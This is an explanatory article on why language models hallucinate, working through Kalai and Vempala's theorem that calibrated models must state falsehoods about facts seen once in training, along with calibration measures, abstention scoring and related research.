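# Hallucination in language models: removable defect or consequence of calibrated prediction?

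## What do hallucination and calibration mean?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

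Some researchers treat false statements as a fault that engineers can repair, by further training or by altering the part of the model responsible, while others see them as a consequence of predicting text well. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents a theoretical case for "inherent inevitability". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe an "unintended outcome" of the way developers train and grade models. The best-known theorem on the subject, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), links false statements about rare facts to calibration, a kind of agreement between a model's probabilities and the world. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their title to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Much of the dispute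 depends on which meaning of "calibration" a writer has in mind.

### Probability, log loss and the two stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. It does this in steps. The text is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole text x = w₁w₂…wₙ is the product of the steps:

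g(x) = g(w₁) × g(w₂ | w₁) × … × g(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here g stands for the model's distribution. To generate text, a computer draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

A language model uses the same probabilities to predict text and to write it, but the two tasks have different standards of success. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" has made a good prediction, but a program that composes such sentences from scratch will nearly always write something false, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened.

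Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, optimises prediction. It adjusts the model to minimise the log loss, also called cross-entropy:

L(g) = E[−log g(x)], with x drawn from p

where p is the distribution of text from which the training data come, and E denotes the average. With natural logarithms, a text to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs 0.69, and one to which it gave 1/100 costs 4.6. The cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model pays heavily for ruling out something that then turns up. Suppose the training data hold no trace of a certain person's birthday. The lowest expected loss then comes from spreading the probability evenly over all 365 dates, and a date drawn from that spread is wrong 364 times in 365. The step-by-step method is not to blame, because the token losses add up exactly to the loss on the whole text.

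Pretraining produces a base model. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture that Adam Kalai gave at MIT, describe it as an initial chatbot that repeatedly applies the next-word predictor. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good dialogue, or use reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when a human rater or an automatic check scores them well. The goal is no longer to match the text distribution. A post-trained model may put most of its probability on "I don't know" (IDK) after a question that web pages almost always follow with a date. This is a poor prediction of web text, but it may be exactly the right answer to the question.

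### What counts as a hallucination

The word "plausible" in the definition excludes gibberish. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two, produced plenty of nonsense, but few readers could have mistaken it for information. Some definitions also require confidence, such as "confident, plausible falsehoods" in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", whether or not they are stated confidently.

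In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose defining hallucination in all cases as inaccurate modelling of some reference world, in a form the user can observe. This covers both a statement that contradicts a knowledge base and a summary that contradicts its source document. The definition usefully requires anyone who builds a test to state which world counts as the truth.

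Closed-domain and open-domain hallucinations need separating, though, when asking whether hallucination is avoidable. In a closed-domain case, the user supplies a source, such as a report to summarise or an image to describe, and the model adds something that is not there. In an open-domain case, the model has only what it learned in training. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, because a checker that can compare the output with the source can filter out the false parts. A related but slightly different distinction is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. This is an intrinsic hallucination because the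 word in the prompt has only one D.

Facts can also be arbitrary or systematic. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody ate last Tuesday, cannot be worked out from other facts. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from a rule. A model that has learned how numbers work can get that inequality right without having met it in training, but it cannot work out an unrecorded birthday. Many researchers call mistakes on systematic facts reasoning errors and keep "hallucination" for mistakes on arbitrary ones. The distinction is not sharp, because if someone has the same lunch in the same place every day, what they ate last Tuesday becomes nearly systematic, and a model that learns the habit will make fewer mistakes about it. Citations are arbitrary in this sense, but authors and publishers repeat them in many places, so a model has several chances to learn them.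 When it invents one anyway, the cause may be how the model stores information, and a different design might fix the problem.

### Three kinds of calibration

The statistician Philip Dawid explained calibration in 1982 using the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they announced a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for the other percentages they announced.

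Calibration is a weak requirement because it concerns only whether stated probabilities match how often events happen, not how much the forecaster knows. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who is always certain and always right is also perfectly calibrated.

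With language models the word has at least three uses.

*Generative calibration* compares the model's output with the text it learned from. Among the statements that a model generates with probability z, the average probability in the true text distribution must also be z. Kalai and Vempala write this as E[p(y) | g(y) = z] = z for every z, where y is a piece of information and not a particular wording. For example, a toy model might make one true statement 60% of the time and four others 10% of the time each. In real text, the first appears 60% of the time and the other four appear 25%, 15%, 0% and 0% of the time. Those four average 10%, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but it generates the last two, which are false, a total of 20% of the time.

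By the same definition, some models that never hallucinate are not good predictors. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a model that only outputs "I don't know". Its falsehood rate is zero, but it is badly miscalibrated because it assigns a probability near 1 to a sentence that is uncommon in real text.

*Confidence calibration* is a forecaster's calibration applied to answers. If a model is calibrated in this sense, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten samples mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. They tested models of 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions.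 Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, although nobody had trained them for it.

They attribute calibration to training on log loss. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from its most likely answers would lower the loss, and pretraining tends to find improvements that easy. They proved part of this argument and support the rest by experiment. The argument also implies that calibration should fail after reinforcement learning, which replaces the log loss objective. It should also fail when a model reasons step by step before answering, even if it is a base model, because at the start the model cannot yet predict which answer its reasoning will reach. The experiments matched both predictions.

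*Behavioural calibration*, a term from the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, means that a model answers when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t stated by the user, and otherwise abstains (declines to answer). A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer at t = 50% and abstain at t = 75%. This policy maximises the model's expected score if a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 75% the penalty is 3, so answering with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. At t = 50% the penalty is 1, and the same answer scores +0.4 on average.

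A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, it could attach a perfectly calibrated percentage to every answer but still answer every question, even when the percentage is 5. Real models show a milder gap between confidence and behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence, computed from the model's token probabilities, predicted when OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained. Without being given a threshold, the model became more likely to abstain than to answer when its confidence fell below about 77%. Confidence therefore affects behaviour, but a cut-off that stayed at 77% whatever the user asked for would suit only users who wanted roughly that level.

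Telling a model the threshold does not ensure that it abstains when it should, either. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with the value of t in each prompt and the matching penalty in the reward. Its refusal rate barely changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Kalai and colleagues (2026) had more success with four much larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but still not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher.

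The distinction between confidence calibration and generative calibration matters most for interpreting a loss of calibration after post-training. OpenAI's measurements of confidence calibration on a multiple-choice exam, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and visibly less so afterwards. The theorem on rare facts concerns generative calibration, which a model must partly give up if it learns to say "I don't know" where web text would give a date. The definitions don't require its confidence in the answers it still gives to become less reliable. Experiments are needed to show whether actual training methods can reduce generative calibration without also reducing confidence calibration.

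### Measuring errors when a model may abstain

The usual yardstick for confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, and the ECE is 5 points. A low value is no proof of usefulness, for the same reason that the forecaster who always says 30% is no use. It also depends on the bins, since a wide one can hide errors that cancel.

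A risk-coverage curve shows how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To plot the curve, evaluators start with only the questions where the model is most confident, then lower the confidence threshold step by step until it answers everything, measuring risk at each level of coverage. If confidence is informative, risk starts low and rises with coverage. The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so halving every confidence score would worsen a well-calibrated model's ECE but leave the curve unchanged.

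A third quantity, the falsehood rate, is the number of false answers divided by the number of all questions, including those the model abstains from answering. "Hallucination rate" sometimes means the falsehood rate and sometimes means risk, and the two can differ widely.

Two hypothetical models each get 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35. The table compares them with two real models, for which it uses OpenAI's figures on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

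| Model | Right | Wrong (falsehood rate) | Abstained | Coverage | Error among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| B | 55% | 10% | 35% | 65% | 15.4% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 75.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54.2% |

A has higher accuracy, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank it first. This is one reason such grading rewards guessing. But A makes four times as many false statements as B. If B is simply A with abstention added, its 35 refusals replaced 5 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

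The falsehood rate alone would not show that B chose well which questions to leave unanswered. If A had abstained on 35 questions at random, it would on average have kept 39 right answers and 26 wrong ones. Its falsehood rate would have dropped from 40% to 26%, but its error rate among the questions it answered would have stayed at 40%.

The two real models differ in the same way as A and B. The newer model's accuracy was two points lower, and its falsehood rate was 49 points lower. Because these are different models, abstention may not account for the whole difference. More than half of the answers the newer model did give were still wrong.

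## Why must a calibrated base model state falsehoods about rare facts?

Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model with good generative calibration must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at some minimum rate. This minimum is close to the monofact rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training data. The result applies to every learning algorithm, regardless of computing power, and holds even if the training data contain no errors. Bad data and weak models can add falsehoods beyond this minimum.

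### A simplified world

The theorem concerns a model that writes documents without a prompt. Each document contains at most one *factoid*, Kalai and Vempala's word for a plausible piece of arbitrary information. A factoid may be true (a fact) or false (a hallucination). Their standard example is a post about who ate what, when, where and why.

A world is first drawn at random. It is a probability distribution over documents, which determines what people write about and how often. The n training documents are independent draws from this distribution, and a learning algorithm turns them into a language model. Let p be the distribution of factoids in real text and g the distribution of factoids in the model's output. Every factoid is either a fact (in F) or a hallucination (in H), and either observed (in O), meaning it appears in the training data, or unobserved (in U). A document that makes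 no claim has an "empty" factoid, which counts as true and observed.

Kalai and Vempala limit each document to one factoid mainly to keep the notation short. They also assume perfect training data, meaning that every fact has some chance of appearing in real text and falsehoods never appear. All observed factoids are therefore true, so every hallucination is an unobserved factoid.

The next assumption, *sparsity*, is that falsehoods far outnumber facts:

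|F| ≤ e^(−s) × |H|

where the vertical bars count the members of a set and a larger s means that facts are scarcer. The exponential form suits statements with several parts, because the possibilities multiply. Suppose a lunch post names one of 100 foods, one of 100 restaurants and one of 100 reasons. For a given person and day there are a million possible posts, of which one is true and 999,999 are false.

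*Regularity*, which Kalai and Vempala call their most important assumption, has two parts. *Regular facts* means that, given the training data, every unobserved factoid is equally likely to be true. *Regular probabilities* means that every unobserved factoid also has the same expected frequency in real text. A simple example is a world whose facts are drawn at random from all the factoids, shuffled, and assigned frequencies from a fixed list. Some facts can appear thousands of times more often than others, as long as nothing about an unseen factoid indicates whether it is true or how common it is.

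### Estimating what the training data left out

The missing mass, p(U), is the probability that the next document drawn from real text states a fact absent from the training data. It can be estimated from the training data alone, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma ciphers and that Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in that data, divided by the number of documents.

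A sample of ten lunch posts might include one lunch that appears in four posts, another that appears in two, and four that appear in one post each. The monofact rate is then 4/10, so the estimated chance that an eleventh post describes a new lunch is 40%.

We can see why this works by removing one post at a time and checking whether the other nine contain its fact. They lack it in exactly four cases, the four lunches that appear once. So 40% of the posts contain a fact missing from the other nine, and an eleventh post should have about a 40% chance of containing a fact missing from the first ten. In general, the average monofact rate in a sample of n documents equals the average missing mass after n − 1 documents, and one more document lowers the average missing mass by at most 1/n.

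We can compute the estimate without knowing the underlying distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it differs from the missing mass by at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n). This bound is useless for ten posts, but for a million documents and δ = 0.01 it is about 0.0073.

Biologists and literary scholars have used the same idea, drawing on things that appear once to learn about things that have not appeared at all. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rare species to learn about species they had not caught, and how a later analysis of Shakespeare's vocabulary suggested that he knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in his surviving works.

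### The bound

Kalai and Vempala's simplest result, their Corollary 1, applies to any sparse, regular world and any learning algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- g(H) is the falsehood rate. The model answers no questions here, so this is the share of generated documents that state a falsehood.
- MF is the monofact rate of the training data.
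- Mis(g, p) is the model's miscalibration, a number from 0 to 1.
- e^(−s) is the largest ratio of facts to falsehoods that the sparsity assumption allows.
- δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, counting the randomness in both the world and the training sample. A smaller δ gives more certainty but larger corrections.
- n is the number of training documents.

To measure miscalibration, we sort the factoids into bins by the probability the model gives them, with each bin covering about the same share of the model's output. Within each bin, we replace every factoid's probability in real text with the bin's average. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the resulting distribution and g, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of factoids. The bound holds for any number of bins.

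### Why the bound holds

Since every hallucination is an unobserved factoid, the falsehood rate equals the probability of generating something unobserved minus the probability of generating an unobserved truth:

g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U)

The proof shows that a calibrated model's g(U) is at least about the missing mass, and that g(F ∩ U) is close to zero.

Calibration makes g(U) large. A calibrated model must match real text on the total probability of every bin, though not necessarily on each factoid. If 20% of real documents state unobserved facts, and the unobserved factoids have bins to themselves, the model must generate unobserved factoids 20% of the time. It can generate them less often only if a bin mixes observed and unobserved factoids, because averaging can then move some probability from the unobserved to the observed. But each observed factoid can gain no more than the average probability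 of the unobserved factoids in its bin. Regularity spreads the expected missing mass evenly over an enormous number of factoids, so these gains are tiny, and the expected total loss is at most e^(−s).

Regularity and sparsity also make g(F ∩ U) small. After training, nothing in the training data makes one unobserved factoid more likely to be true than another, and each is true with probability at most e^(−s). The expected share of the model's guesses that are true is therefore also at most e^(−s), however it distributes them. With one fact per million falsehoods, a model that writes an unobserved factoid in a fifth of its documents would on average state a true one at most once in five million documents. Das and Srivastava (2026) rework the theorem in *Innovation* and write that a model must either "scatter or spike". It can scatter its probability over many unseen statements, almost all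 of which are false, or concentrate it on one, which is almost certainly false.

Kalai and Vempala make this rigorous by reversing the order in which the world and the training data are chosen. They draw the data first and then pick a world consistent with it, rather than picking a world and then drawing data from it. Both orders give the same overall probabilities. In the reversed order, the data determine the model before the truth of the unobserved factoids is settled, so the model cannot depend on that truth.

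The two small quantities add up to at most 2e^(−s) on average. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with high probability, because a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. This step produces the term 3e^(−s)/δ. The square-root term accounts for the error from using the monofact rate in place of the unobservable missing mass.

### A worked example

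Let the training data consist of 1,000,000 documents, of which 200,000 state a fact that no other document states. The monofact rate is 0.20. Let there be one fact per million falsehoods, and set δ = 0.01, so that the result holds with probability at least 99%. The corrections are:

3 × 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0003

√(6 × ln 600 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0062

The subtracted terms total about 0.0065, so a perfectly calibrated model must state a falsehood in at least 0.20 − 0.0065 = 0.1935, or about 19.3%, of its documents.

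If the model is not perfectly calibrated, its falsehood rate plus its miscalibration must be at least 0.1935. A falsehood rate of 10% requires a miscalibration of at least 0.0935, and a rate of 5% requires at least 0.1435. Miao and Kearns tested this relationship on small models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that deliberately miscalibrating the models reduced hallucination.

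At one extreme, a model that only repeats facts from its training data never states a falsehood, because the training data contain none. Its miscalibration must therefore be at least about 0.193. Calculating it directly gives about 0.20, because the model assigns unobserved factoids a probability of zero, while their probability in real text is about 0.20. The model is truthful but predicts text badly, because about one document in five contains one of these factoids.

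### Why the minimum cannot be much higher

Kalai and Vempala also show that no general lower bound on the hallucination rate of calibrated models can be much higher than the monofact rate. They describe an algorithm that memorises the training facts and computes their monofact rate. With probability equal to that rate, it outputs an unobserved factoid chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise it outputs an observed one, also chosen uniformly.

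The algorithm generates unobserved factoids no more often than the monofact rate, so its falsehood rate cannot exceed that rate. It is also nearly calibrated, because it uses only two probability levels, one for observed factoids and one for unobserved factoids, and the Good-Turing estimate sets the balance between them almost correctly. In the worked example, with probability at least 99%, its miscalibration is at most 0.0073 and its falsehood rate is at most 20%.

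This would be a terrible language model, because it writes a fact that appeared once as often as one that appeared a thousand times. The example is enough to settle the mathematical point, but it does not limit how often other calibrated models err. A model that picks uniformly from all factoids, true and false, is perfectly calibrated by Kalai and Vempala's definition, and nearly everything it writes is false.

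### Facts that the theorem leaves out

The bound gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. If K facts are equally common, the chance that any one of them is missing after n draws is about e^(−n/K), a formula that *The Statistical Compass* gives for unseen species. An average of two appearances per fact leaves a missing mass of about 13.5%, and an average of ten leaves about 0.005%. This difference may be why the published version of Kalai and Vempala's paper exempts facts that appear "repeatedly", where the preprint had "more than once".

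References to books and articles are among these repeated facts, except perhaps in the first day or so after publication. In *When calibration goes awry*, the abstract of a talk on the theorem, Kalai writes that the Good-Turing estimate is small for references, even though they have been a "notorious source" of hallucinations.

One version of the bound applies to each type of fact separately. Suppose that, among a million documents, lunches that appear only once account for 15% and references that appear only once account for 0.1%. With two types, δ = 0.01 and the same sparsity as before, the corrections for each type total about 0.0071. A model calibrated on both types must then state false lunches in at least 14.2% of its documents. For references, the corrections exceed the monofact rate of 0.1%, so the bound does not require any false references.

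Kalai and Vempala suggest that models invent references because their capacity is limited and their parameters must store a great deal besides titles. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) analyses that possibility. It considers a model that has seen every fact and must give each plausible statement a confidence score, using a limited number of bits of memory. Facts are arbitrary and sparse, and log loss measures the errors. Guo and Li prove that the best use of the memory is to give high confidence to all the facts and the same high confidence to some of the falsehoods, rather than to forget some facts or become less sure of everything.

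Their formula implies that a model that must accept every fact and may wrongly accept a fraction ε of the falsehoods needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Ten bits per fact bring ε down to about one in a thousand, but if there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the accepted falsehoods still outnumber the facts by a thousand to one. About 20 bits per fact would make the numbers equal. An invented reference can therefore come from lossy memory even when the real one appeared many times in training. The remedy would also differ, since more capacity or a database of references could help with this kind of error. Kalai and Vempala note that consulting a database can help even if developers build it entirely from the training data.

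The theorem also leaves out systematic facts and closed-domain errors.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Real text is not regular, and this can lower the falsehood rate. For example, a model can learn the habits of people who always eat the same lunch. Kalai and Vempala allow for mild irregularity with a number r, which limits how much more probable the likeliest unobserved factoid can be than the average one. The sparsity correction is multiplied by r. In the worked example, r = 100 raises the correction from 0.0003 to 0.03, and the lower bound on the falsehood rate stays positive. At r = 1,000 the correction is 0.3, and the lower bound is no longer positive. A few very predictable people are enough to make r that large, although they might hardly change the model's actual falsehood rate.

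In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) examine a larger departure from regularity. They point out that the original assumptions leave almost no probability for unseen truths, so a model could hardly ever make a discovery. In science, some untested claims are much more plausible than others, so the researchers add a "frontier" of unseen statements that have a substantial chance of being true. If half the frontier statements a model generates are true, it makes one discovery for every falsehood it states there.

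Suppose a calibrated model generates unseen statements 20% of the time, three quarters of them come from the frontier, and half of those are true. Its falsehood rate is then 12.5% instead of nearly 20%, and 7.5% of its output consists of new truths. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose materials and DNA sequences, and found that raising the monofact rate of the training data led to more discoveries. A high monofact rate therefore has a benefit as well as a drawback, but only in fields where the training data help a model tell likely claims from unlikely ones, which they don't for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch.

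The framework's definition of truth may also make the hallucination rate look too high. Das and Srivastava observe that a statement counts as a fact only if it has some chance of appearing in the source text, so a true statement that nobody would ever write down counts as a hallucination. Facts can also overlap. A post about a woman's lunch at a restaurant implies that she has eaten there at some time, so a model could truthfully make the second claim without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this overlap and also concede that documents containing several facts might make hallucination less likely, in which case their bound would not apply.

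The sparsity assumption fails for questions with few possible answers. If each fact has only one corresponding falsehood, as with a coin toss, half of a model's blind guesses are right and the bound guarantees nothing. Birthdays have 364 falsehoods per fact, but the sparsity correction at δ = 0.01 is still 0.82, which is large enough to make the bound useless. This does not mean that a model would guess birthdays well. The average shortfall is at most 2/364, or about 0.0055, but the proof uses Markov's inequality to reach 99% certainty, and that crude inequality inflates the figure.

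Dropping the assumption of regular probabilities also weakens the bound without making models more truthful. If a few unobserved facts could account for most of the missing mass, a calibrated model might put them into bins with observed facts and so generate unobserved factoids less often. Kalai and Vempala's bound for that case multiplies the sparsity correction by n, which raises it from 0.0003 to 300 in the worked example. Das and Srivastava prove a bound that does not weaken as n grows, but it divides the missing mass by the number of facts plus one. With a million facts and a missing mass of 0.20, it guarantees only that the falsehood rate is at least about two in ten million.

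Other departures from the ideal would raise the falsehood rate. Real training data contain errors, which a model that imitates the data will repeat. Some statements that were true during training later become false. Prompts can also raise the rate, since a prompt that asks for the names of people who never existed has no true completion. But a prompt that already contains the relevant facts can make hallucination unnecessary. A later theorem by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues covers prompts and "I don't know" answers.

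### How common are facts that appear once?

The monofact rate of a real training corpus matters more than most of these refinements, and it is less certain than it may seem. Kalai and Vempala argue that some facts appear only once even in a corpus the size of the web, because developers work hard to remove duplicates and because meeting notes and personal posts are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats. They suggest that perhaps half of all lunch posts describe a lunch mentioned only once, but this is an illustrative guess.

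They also appeal to power laws, under which a few items are very common and a long tail of items is rare. In such data, the fraction of distinct items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the sample grows. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports such a long tail for 215 countries and territories in the training corpus of OLMo-2-13B, an open language model. Country names are much too common to be monofacts, so the finding supports only the general shape of the distribution.

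The argument from power laws has a gap, because the monofact rate is a fraction of documents, not of distinct facts. If a million documents contain 10,000 distinct facts and half of those appear once, the monofact rate is 5,000/1,000,000, or 0.5%. For any fixed, finite set of facts, the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. It stays high only if people keep writing about new things as fast as the corpus expands. That is plausible for facts about what people ate for lunch, but much less so for the birthdays of monarchs. The theorem therefore implies a different minimum falsehood rate for each kind of fact.

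### Does pretraining produce the required calibration?

The theorem assumes calibration, which low log loss does not strictly guarantee. Kalai and Vempala show this by altering an arbitrary model so that it outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves as before the remaining 1%, which brings its falsehood rate below 1%. Its log loss rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 per document. This is small for a long document, because the unavoidable part of the loss grows with length. A model can thus have nearly the lowest possible log loss per word and almost never hallucinate.

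Pretraining is unlikely to end with such a model, though, because just outputting "yay" less often would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues make this kind of reasoning exact for confidence calibration by proving that a model is calibrated if and only if no adjustment from a certain family would reduce its loss.

That result and the good confidence calibration of base models are only indirect evidence for the theorem's premise, which concerns how often whole statements appear in generated text. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring generative calibration is computationally intractable for many models, because any fact can be worded in exponentially many ways. They recommend synthetic experiments in which each fact has one standard form.

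### Why hallucination is still not inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because the bound applies only to models that remain calibrated to their training text, and post-training can change that. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI also reject the claim of inevitability, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

A model can abstain by producing a document that makes no claim. Such a document carries the empty factoid, which is never a hallucination. In the worked example, a model could replace every unobserved factoid with an empty document and bring its falsehood rate to zero. Its miscalibration would then be at least 0.1935, because it would make no claim much more often than real text does, but this would not be a loss for someone who wants true statements.

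Giving up calibration, however, does not by itself prevent falsehoods. Das and Srivastava prove that, under sparsity and regular facts, a model's falsehood rate stays close to the rate at which it generates unobserved statements, whether or not it is calibrated. If there is one fact per million falsehoods, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the unobserved statements it generates are false. A model that wrote unobserved statements in 60% of its documents, when real text does so in 20%, would be badly calibrated and also wrong in nearly 60% of its documents. In this framework, only models that never go beyond their training data avoid falsehoods entirely. They suggest that feedback about which statements are true, which the framework leaves out, could reduce falsehoods while still allowing a model to say something new.

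## Does the result hold when a model is prompted and may say "I don't know"?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns a model that writes documents without a prompt, but people mostly use language models by asking them questions, and a model can reply "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for this setting. A model that stays calibrated to its training text (generative calibration) must still give false answers, at a rate close to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer. It then loses generative calibration, but can keep its confidence calibration.

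### From writing text to judging it

The proof compares writing text with deciding whether a given plausible text is valid or an error, a yes/no task that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Writing is in a sense the harder task, because a model that writes only valid texts has implicitly separated them from all the errors it could have written. Researchers have studied classification mistakes for decades, and linking the two tasks lets them apply those results to language models.

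Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, meaning plausible texts with at least one falsehood. Real text follows the distribution p and contains no errors. The model generates text from the distribution g. The Is-It-Valid test draws half its items from real text and half uniformly at random from E.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test without further training. We label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would get if the model spread its whole output evenly over the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

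err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the falsehood rate, the probability that the model generates a text in E.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the threshold rule mislabels.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is |g(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the threshold. It measures miscalibration, and is unrelated to the failure probability that δ stood for in Kalai and Vempala's bound.

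Suppose real text consists of birthday statements about ten people, each mentioned equally often. There are 10 valid statements and 3,640 errors. A model has learned eight of the birthdays and gives each its correct probability of 10%. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 730 possible statements about the other two people. Each gets about 0.02740%, just below the threshold of 0.02747%, so we label them as errors. The label is wrong only for the two true statements, which make up 20% of real text and therefore 10% of the test.

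So err_iiv is 0.10. The texts above the threshold are the eight known birthdays. Their total probability is 80% in both real text and the model's output, so δ is 0. The ratio |V|/|E| is about 0.003, so the falsehood rate must be at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The general proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the mislabelled items are valid texts. If real text falls there 20% of the time, these mistakes make up 10% of the test, and the model's own output must fall there at least 20% − δ of the time. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest of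 the model's output below the threshold is false.

### Why δ should be small after pretraining

According to a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, Vempala said in a talk that pretrained models "must hallucinate" on content they cannot classify. The inequality supports this claim only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small, because δ equals the slope of the log loss under a simple change to the model.

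Multiply the probability of every text in T by a number s, then divide all the probabilities by 1 + (s − 1)g(T), so that they again add up to 1. Real text falls in T with probability p(T), so the loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)g(T))

The slope of this curve at s = 1, where the model is unchanged, is g(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, moving s slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. For example, if 90% of a model's output falls in T but only 80% of real text does, δ is 0.10. Setting s to about 0.44 lowers the model's share to 80% and reduces the loss by about 0.044 per text.

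This argument assumes that some model in the class can approximate the rescaling. A network that writes one token at a time would have to adjust the probabilities of early tokens according to whether the finished text will pass the threshold. That seems easy for one-line birthday statements but less certain for long documents. Training must also find the improvement, and 0.044 is tiny compared with the total loss on a long document.

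The argument also averages the loss over all real text, not over the training sample. A model that reproduces its training documents in exact proportion has a slope of zero on the sample, but its δ on new text is about equal to the missing mass. The argument therefore applies best to models that keep improving on text they have not seen.

A δ of zero is a weak condition. Even a model that picks uniformly from all plausible texts meets it, because no text passes the threshold. This makes the theorem stronger, because it requires the model to match real text on only one set of texts. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing how often fresh real texts and the model's texts pass the threshold.

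### Questions with arbitrary answers

With prompts, each training example is a question paired with a response. The inequality keeps its form, but the threshold now depends on the question with the fewest possible erroneous responses. The ratio is now the largest number of valid responses for any question divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses for any question.

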